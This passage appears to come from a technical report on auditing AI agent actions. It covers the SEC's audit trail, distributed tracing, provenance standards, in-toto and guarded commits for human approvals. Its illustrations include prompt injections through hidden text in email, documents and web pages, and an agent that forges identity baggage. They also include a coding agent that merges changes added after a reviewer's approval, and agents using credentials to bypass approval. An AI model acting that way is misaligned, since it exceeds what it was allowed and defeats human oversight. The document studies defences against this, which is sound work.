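Under the original plan, the system would also have held investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In 2020, the SEC exempted Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers from reporting. In February 2025, it made reporting names, addresses and birth years optional for US individuals. In January 2026, it ended reporting of such details for all customers and required that those already in the system be deleted.

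The audit trail still identifies each customer by a number called the CCID. A broker hashes the customer's tax number before submitting it, and the system converts the result into a CCID that is the same at every broker. A regulator can then see that one person traded through three brokers without knowing who it was. To get the name, the regulator has to ask a broker, often through the old blue sheet system. The hash is weak protection, because US tax numbers have only nine digits and anyone who can run the same function can try all billion possibilities.

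Removing CCIDs would have saved another $6.5 million to $9 million a year in cloud fees, but the SEC kept them. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, also supported keeping them, because without CCIDs regulators couldn't follow one customer across several accounts or brokers.

Critics object to keeping so much information in one place. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In July 2026 the group cited a leak of SEC case files as further evidence of the danger (Randall 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*), though the leak reflects the SEC's data protection in general more than the security of this database. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has a more basic objection, which better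 security would not answer. She points to people's right "to participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing" (quoted in Lofchie, *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*).

The owners' incentives are also in dispute. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote on how it runs, and FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, blames the system's governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

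On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the system itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The American Securities Association, which fears government surveillance, welcomed the plan, although it would put the database under the government's direct control.

A central record of agents' work could be even more revealing than a record of share orders, because task records contain whatever people typed. An organization could keep the text and names in the systems that collected them, and send the central database only keys, times and the fields an auditor needs to compare. A proposed Internet standard goes further and leaves the records with each party. If the central database uses a permanent number for each user, anyone who recognizes one transaction can look up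 all of that user's others. Using a new number for every job would prevent this, but then an auditor couldn't see that one employee had split a $20,000 purchase into five orders to stay under a $5,000 limit.

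## Distributed tracing of an agent's tool calls

Engineers use distributed tracing to find slow or failing parts of large software systems. The first system to handle a request creates an identifier, and each system passes it to the next. The Consolidated Audit Trail, by contrast, gives a stock order a common number only after its software has linked the firms' reports. Google described an influential early tracing system, Dapper, in 2010, and most current tools share its model of a request as a tree of timed operations. Many agent frameworks already produce traces, so traces are an obvious place for an auditor to start.

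### Spans and the traceparent header

A *span* records one timed operation, such as a model call or a database query. It has a name, a start and end time, and an identifier. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. A *trace* is the tree of spans that came from one request. *Context propagation* means passing the trace's identifiers from one system to the next, so that each can attach its spans to the same tree.

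W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that maintains many of the web's standards, defines a header called `traceparent` for this purpose. An invented example is `00-4c1e7a90b2d845f6a3370c9e58d1f264-91b3c07de5a2486f-01`, which has four fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `4c1e…f264`, 32 characters | The same throughout the trace |
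| Parent ID | `91b3…486f`, 16 characters | The caller's current span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its part ("sampled") |

A service that receives this header starts a span with `91b3…486f` as its parent. Before it calls the next service, it replaces that value with its own span's ID and keeps the trace ID unchanged. If a service in the middle forwards the header but records nothing, the tree has a gap, but the later spans still share the trace ID. In the stock-order chain, by contrast, a broker that filed no reports would split the history into two unconnected parts.

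If another system capitalizes the letters in the parent ID of a `traceparent` header, the recipient must ignore the header and start a new trace. Two optional headers can accompany it. `tracestate` holds data for monitoring vendors, and `baggage` holds names and values that the application's developers choose. In April 2023, W3C published a candidate for a second version of the standard, which adds a flag for randomly generated trace IDs.

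### OpenTelemetry's names for agent work

The header links spans but doesn't standardize what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes widely used tracing libraries, is working on common names for the fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists newer operations for planning steps and whole workflows.

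Two more identifiers help join records. The conversation ID groups the messages in one chat, which can produce many traces. The tool-call ID links the model's request for a tool to the tool's reply. An example in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a stray space before the ID in the reply, so an exact match with the ID in the request would fail.

These conventions are still in development. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of August 21 that repository had no official release, according to Wang. Libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old field names until a developer opts in to the new ones, so two services at one company can use different names for the same field. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for tracing agents that run on the Kubernetes platform,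 still puts the model's provider in `gen_ai.system`, which the current conventions call `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searches for only one name will miss every span that has the other.

### Trace context in the Model Context Protocol

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol, dated July 28, 2026, puts the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. The protocol also runs over local connections that have no web headers, so a header alone wouldn't cover every case. A call to change a delivery address might look like this, without the protocol's own required fields:

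```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_address",
    "arguments": {"order": "5512", "address": "8 Mill Lane"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4c1e7a90b2d845f6a3370c9e58d1f264-91b3c07de5a2486f-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for distributed tracing but doesn't require anyone to send them. A server can process a request that has no trace context, although it must reject one that lacks the protocol version.

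The exact names matter because each library looks for them. In an example from the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal that documented them, a developer would break the trace by adding the protocol's usual prefix to `traceparent`.

Tools vary in their support for linking traces. *MCP Tracing*, by the monitoring software maker Langfuse, explains that the client and server produce separate traces by default, and that developers can link them by passing the trace data along. The agent framework Strands Agents adds this data to outgoing calls itself. To read the data on the server, the framework had to patch private parts of version 1 of the MCP software package, but version 2 passes it on without a patch.

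### From a message to a database write

Suppose an employee of an online shop types, "Send order 5512 to 8 Mill Lane instead." The agent calls a model, the model chooses the `update_address` tool, and the shop's order server changes the database. If every system passes the context on, the trace has five spans (with shortened identifiers):

| Span | Parent | Written by | Operation | Other contents |
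| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a107` | None | Harness | `invoke_agent order-helper` | Conversation `conv_73` |
| `b2c4` | `a107` | Harness | `chat` | Model name, token counts |
| `91b3` | `a107` | Harness | `execute_tool update_address` | Tool call `call_9` |
| `d46e` | `91b3` | Order server | `tools/call update_address` | No error |
| `e5f0` | `d46e` | Order server | `UPDATE orders` | One row changed |

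The trace contains much of the action record. Two systems recorded the call, so the auditor doesn't depend only on the harness. But by default, neither span includes the order number or the new address.

The last span is only partial evidence of the effect. The order server wrote it when the `UPDATE` command succeeded, but the database could still have rolled back the change if a later step of the same transaction failed. The database's change log is better evidence if it stores the trace ID or something else that an auditor can match to the trace.

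The trace includes the employee's message, which is the task record, only if someone has turned on prompt recording. It contains no disclosure or approval records. OpenTelemetry's list of operations doesn't include human approval, so this trace would look the same whether a manager had approved the new address in another application or nobody had asked for approval. A developer can add an approval span, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret it.

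### Sampling

Recording every request takes a lot of computing resources, so tracing systems usually keep a sample. Dapper's first production version kept an average of one trace in 1,024. At that rate, an auditor looking for a specific deletion has about a 0.1% chance of finding its trace.

The services also have to record the same requests. If four services each keep 10% of requests independently, only one request in 10,000 has a complete trace, compared with one in ten if they all follow the first service's choice. The sampled flag passes that choice on, but W3C treats it as a recommendation, partly because a later service may be too busy to record the request.

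Some tracing systems wait until a request has finished and keep only the traces of slow or failed requests. This works well for debugging but badly for finding unapproved changes, which may be fast and return no error. Deciding at the start is no better, because the first service sets the sampling flag before the model has chosen a tool. An organization that wants a record of every change has to write that record regardless of the flag.

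### Context lost between systems

When a request arrives without a `traceparent` header, the receiving service creates a new trace ID. Nothing fails, and the new trace looks like a normal trace of a separate request.

OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, names background jobs, queue consumers and mixtures of old and new systems as places where a trace can break. If the order server puts address changes in a queue for another program to process, the server has to copy the trace context into each message, and the other program has to read it. A span can have only one parent, so a program that processes 50 messages as one batch can't use the parent field to connect its span to all 50. OpenTelemetry allows extra links to other spans, but a developer has to add them.

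A scheduled job has no incoming request. If the employee asks the agent to change the address on Monday at nine, a timer starts the work, so the scheduler must store the original context with the job.

Outside companies may break the trace on purpose. W3C allows a service to restart a trace at a trust boundary, for instance to stop others from linking its requests. Restarting also helps with security, because an attacker who can send trace IDs to a public service can forge collisions that make its monitoring data useless, or set the sampled flag on every request and run up its monitoring bill. The supplier in the monitor example would therefore have good reason to discard the buyer's trace ID. It has more reason to keep an approval number that the buyer sends as a customer reference, because that number is part of the order and both companies may need it to settle a dispute.

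There are few public figures on how many production traces are incomplete, so an organization probably has to measure its own rate. The shop could take a week of address changes from the database's change log and count how many have a trace that leads back to an employee's message. A simpler check is to count the traces that begin at the order server. If only agents are supposed to call that server, each of these traces means that either the context got lost or somebody bypassed the agent. This check misses any change that produced no spans.

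### A pause for approval

Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve address changes. The employee requests one at 4:50 p.m. on Tuesday, and the harness saves the agent's state and stops. The manager approves the change at 9:10 the next morning, and a new process loads the saved state and calls the tool. Unless the harness also saved the trace context, the request and the change are recorded in separate traces.

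The conversation ID can link the two traces. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires that ID on every span its software groups into a conversation. OpenTelemetry asks for it only when it is available, and lets developers who manage their own chat histories decide whether to add it. Even if every span has the ID, it can't distinguish two decisions in the same chat. If the manager approved the change to order 5512 and refused one to order 5513, both decisions would have the ID `conv_73`. Putting the approval number on Wednesday's first span would identify the right decision.

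The Model Context Protocol has a similar pause. A server that needs an answer from the user returns an interim result, and the client then resends the original request with the answer attached. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July version removed an identifier for prompts that send the user to a web page. A server that needs to link such a prompt to the retry now has to put its own identifier in the `requestState` field.

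### Retries

Kube Agentic Networking recommends using the same trace ID for all attempts at a task, because agents often change the arguments or choose another tool when they retry. An auditor can then see the attempts together. But two orders in one trace could be a duplicate or two intended purchases, and a trace ID doesn't block duplicates the way an idempotency key does.

A complete trace can sometimes show where a duplicate order came from. The supplier's two spans have different parents if the harness sent the order twice, one for each attempt, but the same parent if the network delivered a single request twice. Li tested the second fault, which the agent's log doesn't record. The supplier's spans would reveal it if the supplier had continued the trace and was willing to share its part.

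The `id` in a Model Context Protocol message can't be used to join a tool call's records. It only has to be unique among the sender's unanswered requests, so the same ID can appear many times in a day. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must resend the request with a new ID.

### Prompts and arguments left out

OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts, model outputs and system instructions optional, and warns that they are likely to contain personal or other sensitive data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* says that recording the full contents of tool calls and their results is also optional. With the default settings, which leave these contents out, an auditor can tell that the agent changed an address but can't compare the new address with the approved one.

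Recording everything creates a second copy of customers' data in a monitoring system that many engineers may be able to search. Libraries may also let users shorten long messages, which could cut off a spending limit stated at the end of a request. Kube Agentic Networking suggests storing a hash of the prompt instead. An auditor can use the hash to check a copy of the prompt that the shop keeps elsewhere under tighter access rules, but can't recover the prompt from the hash if nobody kept it.

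### Cause and permission

A parent link shows that one operation led to another, but not that anyone had permission. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to delete a customer's file. If the agent obeys, the trace leads from the employee's request through a model call to the deletion, with no parent links missing. The trace could have the same shape if the employee had asked for the deletion. Provenance graphs can add which data went into each step, but that doesn't show whether the step was permitted either.

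Kube Agentic Networking found no OpenTelemetry fields for the outcome of a permission check, so it proposes a span that names the deciding rule and records `allow` or `deny`. In its example, an agent working for a support employee calls `delete_customer_data`. A gateway between the agent and the tool finds that the support role lacks the privilege to call it and returns error 403. The gateway's authorization span records the action as `deny` and the outcome as `success`, meaning that the check itself worked.

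The harness's span for the same call has the status `OK`. This may be a mistake in the example, or it may mean only that the harness sent the request. Either way, an auditor who counted successful calls from the harness's spans would include a deletion that never happened.

The proposed spans would be an improvement because an auditor could see which rule allowed a call. But a rule that lets support staff change addresses isn't evidence that a manager approved the change to 8 Mill Lane.

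### Debugging data and audit evidence

Tracing libraries typically discard spans when their buffer is full, so that monitoring doesn't slow the application down. An engineer can usually still find a slow database from a few hundred traces, but an auditor may need the one that is missing. For a payment or a deletion, it would therefore be safer for the harness to refuse the action if it can't first save an audit record.

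Gaps in the data are also easy to overlook, because a dashboard looks the same whether nothing has happened or a system has stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). An auditor can tell the difference by comparing the traces with a count from the database's change log.

Wang points out that OpenTelemetry lets whoever operates the system decide how long to store traces. A team that uses traces to fix last week's faults has little reason to pay to store them for three years, and privacy rules may give it a reason to delete them. But a customer could dispute an address change months later. One option is for the shop to keep a small audit record of each change for years, with the approval number, the arguments or their hash, the result and the trace ID, and let the detailed trace expire after a few weeks. The audit record has to make sense on its own, since the trace will eventually be deleted.

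### User and agent identity in baggage

Developers could add the missing identities to make traces usable for auditing. Kube Agentic Networking proposes putting a `user.id` and an `agent.id` in baggage, so that every later service receives them. IBM documents a gateway, ContextForge, that can copy selected web headers into baggage to carry a tenant, user or request ID.

This would help with ordinary searches, such as finding every database write made on behalf of one employee, even when all the agents share a service account. But baggage usually travels alongside the trace context, so a queue or an outside service that drops one may well drop the other. Also, if nobody removes the baggage at the company's boundary, outside suppliers receive the employee's identifier.

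Baggage also has no signature. Suppose the employee's agent passes work to a second agent, which follows hidden instructions in a document and changes `user.id` to the finance director's. Every later service would record the director as the user, and the records would all agree. The name a client gives itself in Model Context Protocol has the same weakness, and the protocol's specification tells developers not to rely on it for security decisions.

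The proposal's baggage is meant for decisions such as authorization, where a false value would do more harm than in a search. The gateway should at least discard any incoming `user.id`, take the user's identity from a credential it can verify, and write that identity on its own span. The example request in the proposal already includes an access token that could serve as this credential.

Even a verified identity doesn't show what the person approved. Both orders for 20 monitors would have had the same user and agent. An approval number in baggage would be more useful. A proposed Internet standard defines separate headers for this kind of audit data. But an agent can attach a genuine approval number to the wrong call. The order server would therefore have to look up the approval, compare its order and address with those in the call, and check that no earlier call had used the approval.

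## Provenance standards: recording how a result was produced

A trace shows which operation led to which, but by default it omits the documents and values that went into each one. *Provenance* is a record of which inputs, activities and actors produced a result. Two provenance standards predate today's AI agents. PROV is a general vocabulary for describing what happened, and in-toto checks the steps of building software against a signed plan.

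### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three main types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a contract. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or a program. In the monitor example, the purchasing agent and the manager who approves its order are both agents in PROV's sense.

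An entity's aspects are fixed, so changing a thing produces a new entity. If the purchasing agent corrects the price on an approval card, the old and new cards are separate entities, and the record can show which one the manager used.

Four relations do most of the work:

- `used`: an activity began to use an entity.
- `wasGeneratedBy`: an activity finished producing an entity.
- `wasAssociatedWith`: an agent had a role in an activity.
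- `actedOnBehalfOf`: one agent acted for another, which keeps some of the responsibility.

The last relation can form a delegation chain. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them bear some responsibility, but the record doesn't show how much each one bears.

### The monitor order as a graph

Part of the monitor order might look like this in PROV, with simplified names:

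| Statement | Meaning | Who could supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `used(prepare, request)` | Preparing the card drew on the employee's request | Harness |
| `wasGeneratedBy(card, prepare)` | This step produced the card for $4,800 | Harness |
| `wasAssociatedWith(prepare, purchasing-agent)` | The purchasing agent did it | Harness |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing-agent, employee)` | The purchasing agent was working for the employee | Harness |
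| `used(decide, card)` | The manager's decision drew on the card | Approval system |
| `wasGeneratedBy(approval, decide)` | The decision produced an approval | Approval system |
| `used(book1, approval)` | The first booking drew on the approval | Supplier |
| `wasGeneratedBy(S-1041, book1)` | It produced order S-1041 | Supplier |
| `used(book2, approval)` | The second booking drew on the same approval | Supplier |
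| `wasGeneratedBy(S-1042, book2)` | It produced order S-1042 | Supplier |

Arrows in the diagrams of W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) point from later things to earlier ones. In a diagram drawn this way, an auditor can start at order S-1042 and follow the arrows back through the second booking, the approval, the decision and the card to the request. The path from S-1041 meets this one at the approval, so the auditor can see that one order is a duplicate.

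In PROV, many activities can use the same entity, so the second use of an approval isn't an error. But PROV can also record that an activity used something up. In W3C's example, redeeming a "buy one beer, get one free" offer both uses and invalidates it. Any use has to come before the invalidation, so if the first booking invalidated the approval in the same way, the second would break that rule. A program that checks the record could flag this, but only after the supplier had booked both orders.

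The supplier can provide its `used` statements only if the approval number came with the order. It might also file the approval under its own number. Auditors can use PROV's `alternateOf` relation to record that two identifiers refer to the same thing, but PROV doesn't provide a join key, so somebody still has to work out which identifiers match.

A valid PROV record can also have large gaps. For example, it can give the time an order was created without naming the activity that created it. PROV lets a writer group statements into a *bundle* and record who made the bundle, which helps readers judge the statements. An auditor could then tell the harness's account of S-1042 from the supplier's.

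### PROV-AGENT: a 3D printer and a language model

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The team works at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories where a single job can run across lab instruments, cloud services and a supercomputer.

PROV-AGENT makes `AIAgent` a kind of PROV agent. It adds two activities, `AgentTool` for running a tool and `AIModelInvocation` for calling a model. A model call uses a `Prompt` and an `AIModel` and generates a `ResponseData` entity. The `AIModel` holds the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relies on a model's answer, PROV's `wasInformedBy` links the tool run to the model call. Ordinary computing tasks go into the same graph, so an auditor can follow a number from a sensor through a simulation into a prompt.

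To capture this, a developer adds one line, a *decorator*, above the code of each tool, and the software then records the inputs and outputs of every run. The developer also puts the model in a wrapper that saves the prompt, the reply, the model's settings and optionally the response time. A central service collects the records into one database while the job runs. Runs of a tool without the decorator, and model calls that bypass the wrapper, would presumably be missing from the graph.

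The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model predicts the results of several options for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent that calls GPT-4o then chooses one, using the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. A bad choice can therefore affect every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. The team ran its queries on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

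Souza and colleagues show how the graph could answer five questions:

1. What data lay behind a decision, all the way back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, what were the scored options, and what reasons did the model give?
3. What were the prompt and reply behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision affect later steps?
5. Where did an error begin, and where did it spread?

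For the third question, the query traces the decision back to the tool run that produced it, and then to the model call with its prompt and reply. A user can ask in plain English through a chat window.

The evaluation, which the paper calls preliminary, shows that these paths exist in the graph. It gives no figures for the recording's slowdown or storage use, or for how often users found the true source of an error. The third question also applies only after someone has noticed that a decision is wrong.

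The fifth question may be harder to answer in practice than it looks. Each decision draws on the one before, so the history of a decision at layer 1,000 includes 999 earlier decisions. The graph lists all of them as possible sources of the error, and someone has to work out which one caused it.

PROV-AGENT defines no special types for an approval or for the screen an approver saw, though plain PROV could describe both. It would cover the action record best. The printer's sensor readings from the next layer could form part of the effect record, since the agent doesn't produce them.

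### Relations that PROV lacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and proposed nine relations for describing an agent's run. PROV already has three of them, has a weaker form of four, and lacks the other two. The examples here come from the monitor order, with some invented details:

| Relation | Example | In PROV? | How to establish it |
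| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | A model call had a price list in its context | Yes | Read the log |
| Generate | A tool call produced a quote | Yes | Read the log |
| Derive | The price on the card came from the list | Yes | Compare the contents, or take the agent's word |
| Depend on | A different list would have changed the order | Weaker form | Rerun the step |
| Trigger | The timeout caused the second attempt | Weaker form | Read the log if the harness retries automatically; otherwise rerun |
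| Update | A new delivery address replaced the old one | Weaker form | Read the log if the system keeps versions |
| Invalidate | A newer list made the quote unusable | Weaker form | Judge the contents |
| Support | The list shows that $240 is the right price | No | Judge the contents |
| Contradict | The list and the supplier's website disagree | No | Judge the contents |

PROV lacks the last two because its relations describe how things were produced and don't compare their contents. Suppose the price list offers the monitor at $240 for orders of 50 or more, and the agent puts $240 on a card for 20. A PROV record could correctly show that the price on the card derives from the list, but the list doesn't support that price for an order of 20. An auditor who checked only that the card had a source would miss the mistake.

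Someone has to read both documents to judge whether one supports the other, and two readers may disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be and reporting how often readers agree. They also recommend recording where each link came from. The harness may have logged it, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it, for instance by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

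An auditor of approvals would want a tenth relation, linking an action to the rule or decision that permitted it. Wang and colleagues considered adding one but left the question open, because the works they reviewed express authorization only indirectly. In the monitor graph, `used(book2, approval)` is also indirect. It records that the booking used the approval, but the approval may have covered a different quantity, or only one order.

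None of the tracing systems in the comparison is reported to sign its records or make them tamper-evident, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

### in-toto: comparing a signed plan with signed steps

A PROV record can name the *plan* an agent was following, and W3C mentions checking the work against the plan as one use. But PROV doesn't specify what a plan must contain, so it isn't enough on its own to check the work. in-toto can check work against a plan, but only for a narrower kind of work.

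Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed *in-toto* for software supply chains, the steps that turn source code into a program on somebody's computer. Protecting each step separately had not been enough. In one attack, hackers broke into a web server and redirected downloads of the Linux Mint operating system to a modified disk image. Although every package in the image was signed and the image did not match the checksums on the site, the attackers controlled about a hundred computers within hours.

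in-toto has three parts:

- The *layout* is a plan signed by the project's owner. It lists the steps, the keys of the people or machines allowed to perform each one, rules for the files that go in and come out, and an expiry date.
- A *link* is a signed record of one step, made by whoever performed it. It contains hashes of the input and output files, along with any error messages.
- The *verifier* runs on the user's side before installation. It checks the signatures and the expiry date, confirms that every step has enough links from the right parties, and compares the hashes.

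In the paper's example, the first step produces a source file, `foo.c`, and a translation file. The second step turns `foo.c` into a program, `foo`, and the third packages the program with the translation. If an attacker replaces `foo` between the second and third steps, its hash in the third link does not match its hash in the second, and verification fails. An owner can also require several parties to perform the same step and agree on the result.

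Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated that three deployments of in-toto could have addressed 83% to 100% of past supply chain attacks. A false link signed with a valid key is harder to detect, although the layout limits which steps that key can sign for.

Comparing the output of one step with the input of another is close to matching an approval with an action. Suppose a purchasing department signs a layout with three steps: the agent writes a quote, a manager approves it, and the agent sends the order. The layout requires the quote to have the same hash in all three steps. If the agent changes the price after the approval, the hashes differ. The department doesn't need to know the price when it signs the layout, because the rule compares the hashes with each other.

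To stop a bad order, the employer would have to run the verifier before the order is sent. The agent could prepare the order as a file, and a separate program could check the links and then send it.

That still wouldn't prevent the duplicate monitors. A software company wants people to install the same package many times, so an in-toto layout doesn't limit how often the result can be used. The order file would pass verification at 10:03 and again at 10:04. The employer would need an idempotency key or an approval that works only once.

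### Agents that choose their steps as they go

A software build follows much the same steps every time, but nobody can list in advance the steps an agent will take to find out why a payment failed. It might search two systems or twelve, because each result affects where it looks next.

An organization could sign a layout that allows any tool in any order, but then almost any behavior would pass. It could also have the agent draft a plan for a person to sign, and ask for a new signature whenever the plan changes. On a job with many surprises, the approver could get so many requests that they stop reading them.

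It's probably more practical to let the agent search freely and put strict rules on the steps that change something. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* offers a precedent. A developer named Bob edits the source code by hand, so the step has no expected command, but the verifier still requires Bob's signed link and checks which files went into the step. An agent's investigation could be a single step of this kind, followed by a fixed sequence for drafting, approving and sending a refund.

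However, the free step needs limits on what the agent can reach, because in-toto checks the files that pass from step to step. If the agent emails a customer's bank details to an outsider during its investigation but changes no files, all the hashes will still match. Detecting the email would require a record from another system, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example.

### In the context, but not necessarily the cause

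A provenance record can show that a document was in an agent's context when it acted, but that doesn't prove the document caused the action. W3C makes the same point with the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it.

Suppose a purchasing agent reads the company's buying policy, two reviews and a supplier's web page, and then chooses that supplier's $310 monitor. The web page contains hidden text telling AI agents to buy the monitor. The provenance graph shows that the model call used all four documents, but it would look the same whether the agent followed the hidden text or ignored it and followed a review.

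To find out whether the page affected the agent's choice, an auditor has to change the input and see whether the action changes, as Wang and colleagues explain. Recording more detail isn't enough. Neither is a single rerun, because a model's choices are partly random. Suppose the agent chooses the $310 monitor in 18 of 20 reruns with the page and 3 of 20 without it. If those rates are typical, at most 3 of the 18 choices would have happened without the page, so at least 15 (83%) depended on it. The original choice probably did too, but the auditor can't be certain.

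Testing one document at a time can also mislead. If a review praised the same monitor, the agent might still choose it after the auditor removed either the review or the page, so neither would seem to matter, even though removing both could change the choice. Testing every combination would mean 15 different removals with four documents and 1,023 with ten.

To rerun an agent's task, an auditor needs the exact prompt, the tools' replies and the same model with the same settings. PROV-AGENT records much of this, but the cloud provider may have withdrawn the model by then. The auditor also has to replace the real tools with simulated ones, or the rerun will repeat real actions, such as ordering monitors.

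Asking the agent why it chose the monitor takes much less work, but the answer is only more text from the model. The second printer question has this weakness because the "reasoning" the query retrieves is the model's reply.

A provenance record is better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. If the record is complete and no step in a run used a particular document or anything derived from it, that document can't have influenced the run. An investigator might be able to narrow a search of 500 files on a shared drive to the four that the agent read.

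The cause of an action can matter even when someone approved it. If the manager approved the $310 monitor, the company would still want to know about the hidden text, because an outsider may have used it to influence the choice the manager approved.

Wang and colleagues recommend that organizations that need to investigate causes log each step and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to rerun steps and a consistent method for judging evidence. Logging every token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) would cost more and wouldn't provide that ability or method.

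## Guarded commits: tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

Tracing and provenance standards don't define a record for human approvals, so an auditor depends on whatever the approval software logged. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, the steps that led to it or the rules that applied. They propose having a program compare each irreversible action with the stored approval before it runs, and block the action if the two don't match.

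The main example is a code merge. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it adds the change to the shared version. Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request that corrects a shipping fee. Alice reads the changed lines, sees that the automated tests passed and approves. Ten minutes later the agent adds a change to the deployment settings and merges everything. The log still correctly records that Alice approved the pull request, but she never saw the new settings.

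### What approval logs already contain

A GitHub review record includes the reviewer's name, the time, and a commit ID, which identifies one exact version of the code. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site can also require approval before merging. It records the set of changes that the reviewer approved, and a team can choose to have it dismiss the approval if those changes are later altered. If the team leaves that setting off, a developer can merge code that differs from what the reviewer approved, as OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns. By default, administrators can bypass these rules.

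An auditor can use the commit ID to find the code that Alice approved, but can't tell from it which test results she saw or which version of the company's review rules applied.

Approvals of an agent's individual commands can leave a less detailed record. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the log of Claude Code, a coding agent. If a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the log labels that decision `user_permanent`. In the interactive command-line version, later calls that match the saved rule are labeled `config`, as are calls that company policy allows and calls to inherently safe tools. The log entry doesn't show which reason applied. An auditor can link each decision to the tool's result through a shared ID, but can't trace a `config` entry to the person who gave the original approval.

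### From the review to the merge

In a guarded commit, the merge would go like this:

1. A program called the transaction manager opens a transaction. It fixes the version of the company's approval rules and the last ledger entry that the transaction can rely on.
2. The system assembles the evidence that the rules require, such as the changed lines, the test output and the repository's policies. This bundle is the *snapshot*, and Alice reviews it on her screen.
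3. Alice approves, edits or rejects the change. The manager adds her decision to the *approval ledger*, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry refers to the snapshot and contains the code's hash, Alice's identity and credentials, the version of the rules and the time.
4. The agent asks for the merge. The *commit adapter*, the only program that holds the merge credential, checks the entry and either merges the code or refuses.

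The credential matters because, with agents, approving an action and carrying it out have become separate. Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically also had the login needed to perform it. Now the agent may hold the credential while Alice reviews the code in another application, so the agent can merge without her approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. An agent with that access could bypass the adapter, and the ledger would have no record of what it did.

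GitHub already offers ways to keep credentials from an agent. Its *Deployments and environments* describes secrets that an automated job can't read until a required reviewer approves the job. Once it has the secret, the job can presumably do anything the secret permits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a design closer to the adapter, in which the agent has no write permission and can only file a request, which a separate job carries out. Support for merges in this design is still experimental.

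### Four conditions

The adapter acts only if all four conditions hold:

| Condition | In plain words | A merge it would block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path covered | The steps that led to the merge include the type of approval required for that route | The change affects deployment settings, which need an operations engineer's approval, and Alice isn't one |
| Rules and ledger fixed | The decision refers to the rules and ledger entries that the transaction started with | Alice's decision refers to last month's rules |
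| Artifact unchanged | The code has the same hash as in the approval | The agent added a line after Alice approved |
| Reuse valid | An earlier approval or automatic rule that replaces a new review passes its own checks | The earlier reviewer no longer has permission to approve |

For the path condition, either the software that runs the workflow records the steps or a validator reconstructs them from signed events. The model never reports its own path. The recorded or reconstructed path must match a route in a plan that the validator has already checked.

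Simple versions of the artifact condition exist elsewhere. GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* records a customer's request for a merge call that names the expected commit and fails if that commit isn't the latest. Guarded commits also allow for edits. If Alice corrects a line herself, the ledger stores the hashes of the original code, her edit and the result, and the adapter merges only the result.

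Because the rules are fixed at the start, the merge can still go through under the old rules if the company tightens its rules while Alice is reading. The evidence can also go out of date, for instance if somebody discovers a security flaw in a library that the code uses. *Arya Forge* (2026), which covers approvals for releasing financial datasets, recommends a separate freshness check wherever current evidence matters. For a merge, the adapter could rerun the tests just before acting.

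None of the agent tools and workflow systems that Bindschaedler and colleagues surveyed combined all four conditions without extra configuration. Their own guarantee holds only if the manager, validator, adapter and ledger are trustworthy. If one company runs all four components, an outside auditor still needs a second source, such as GitHub's own merge history.

### Storing the screen

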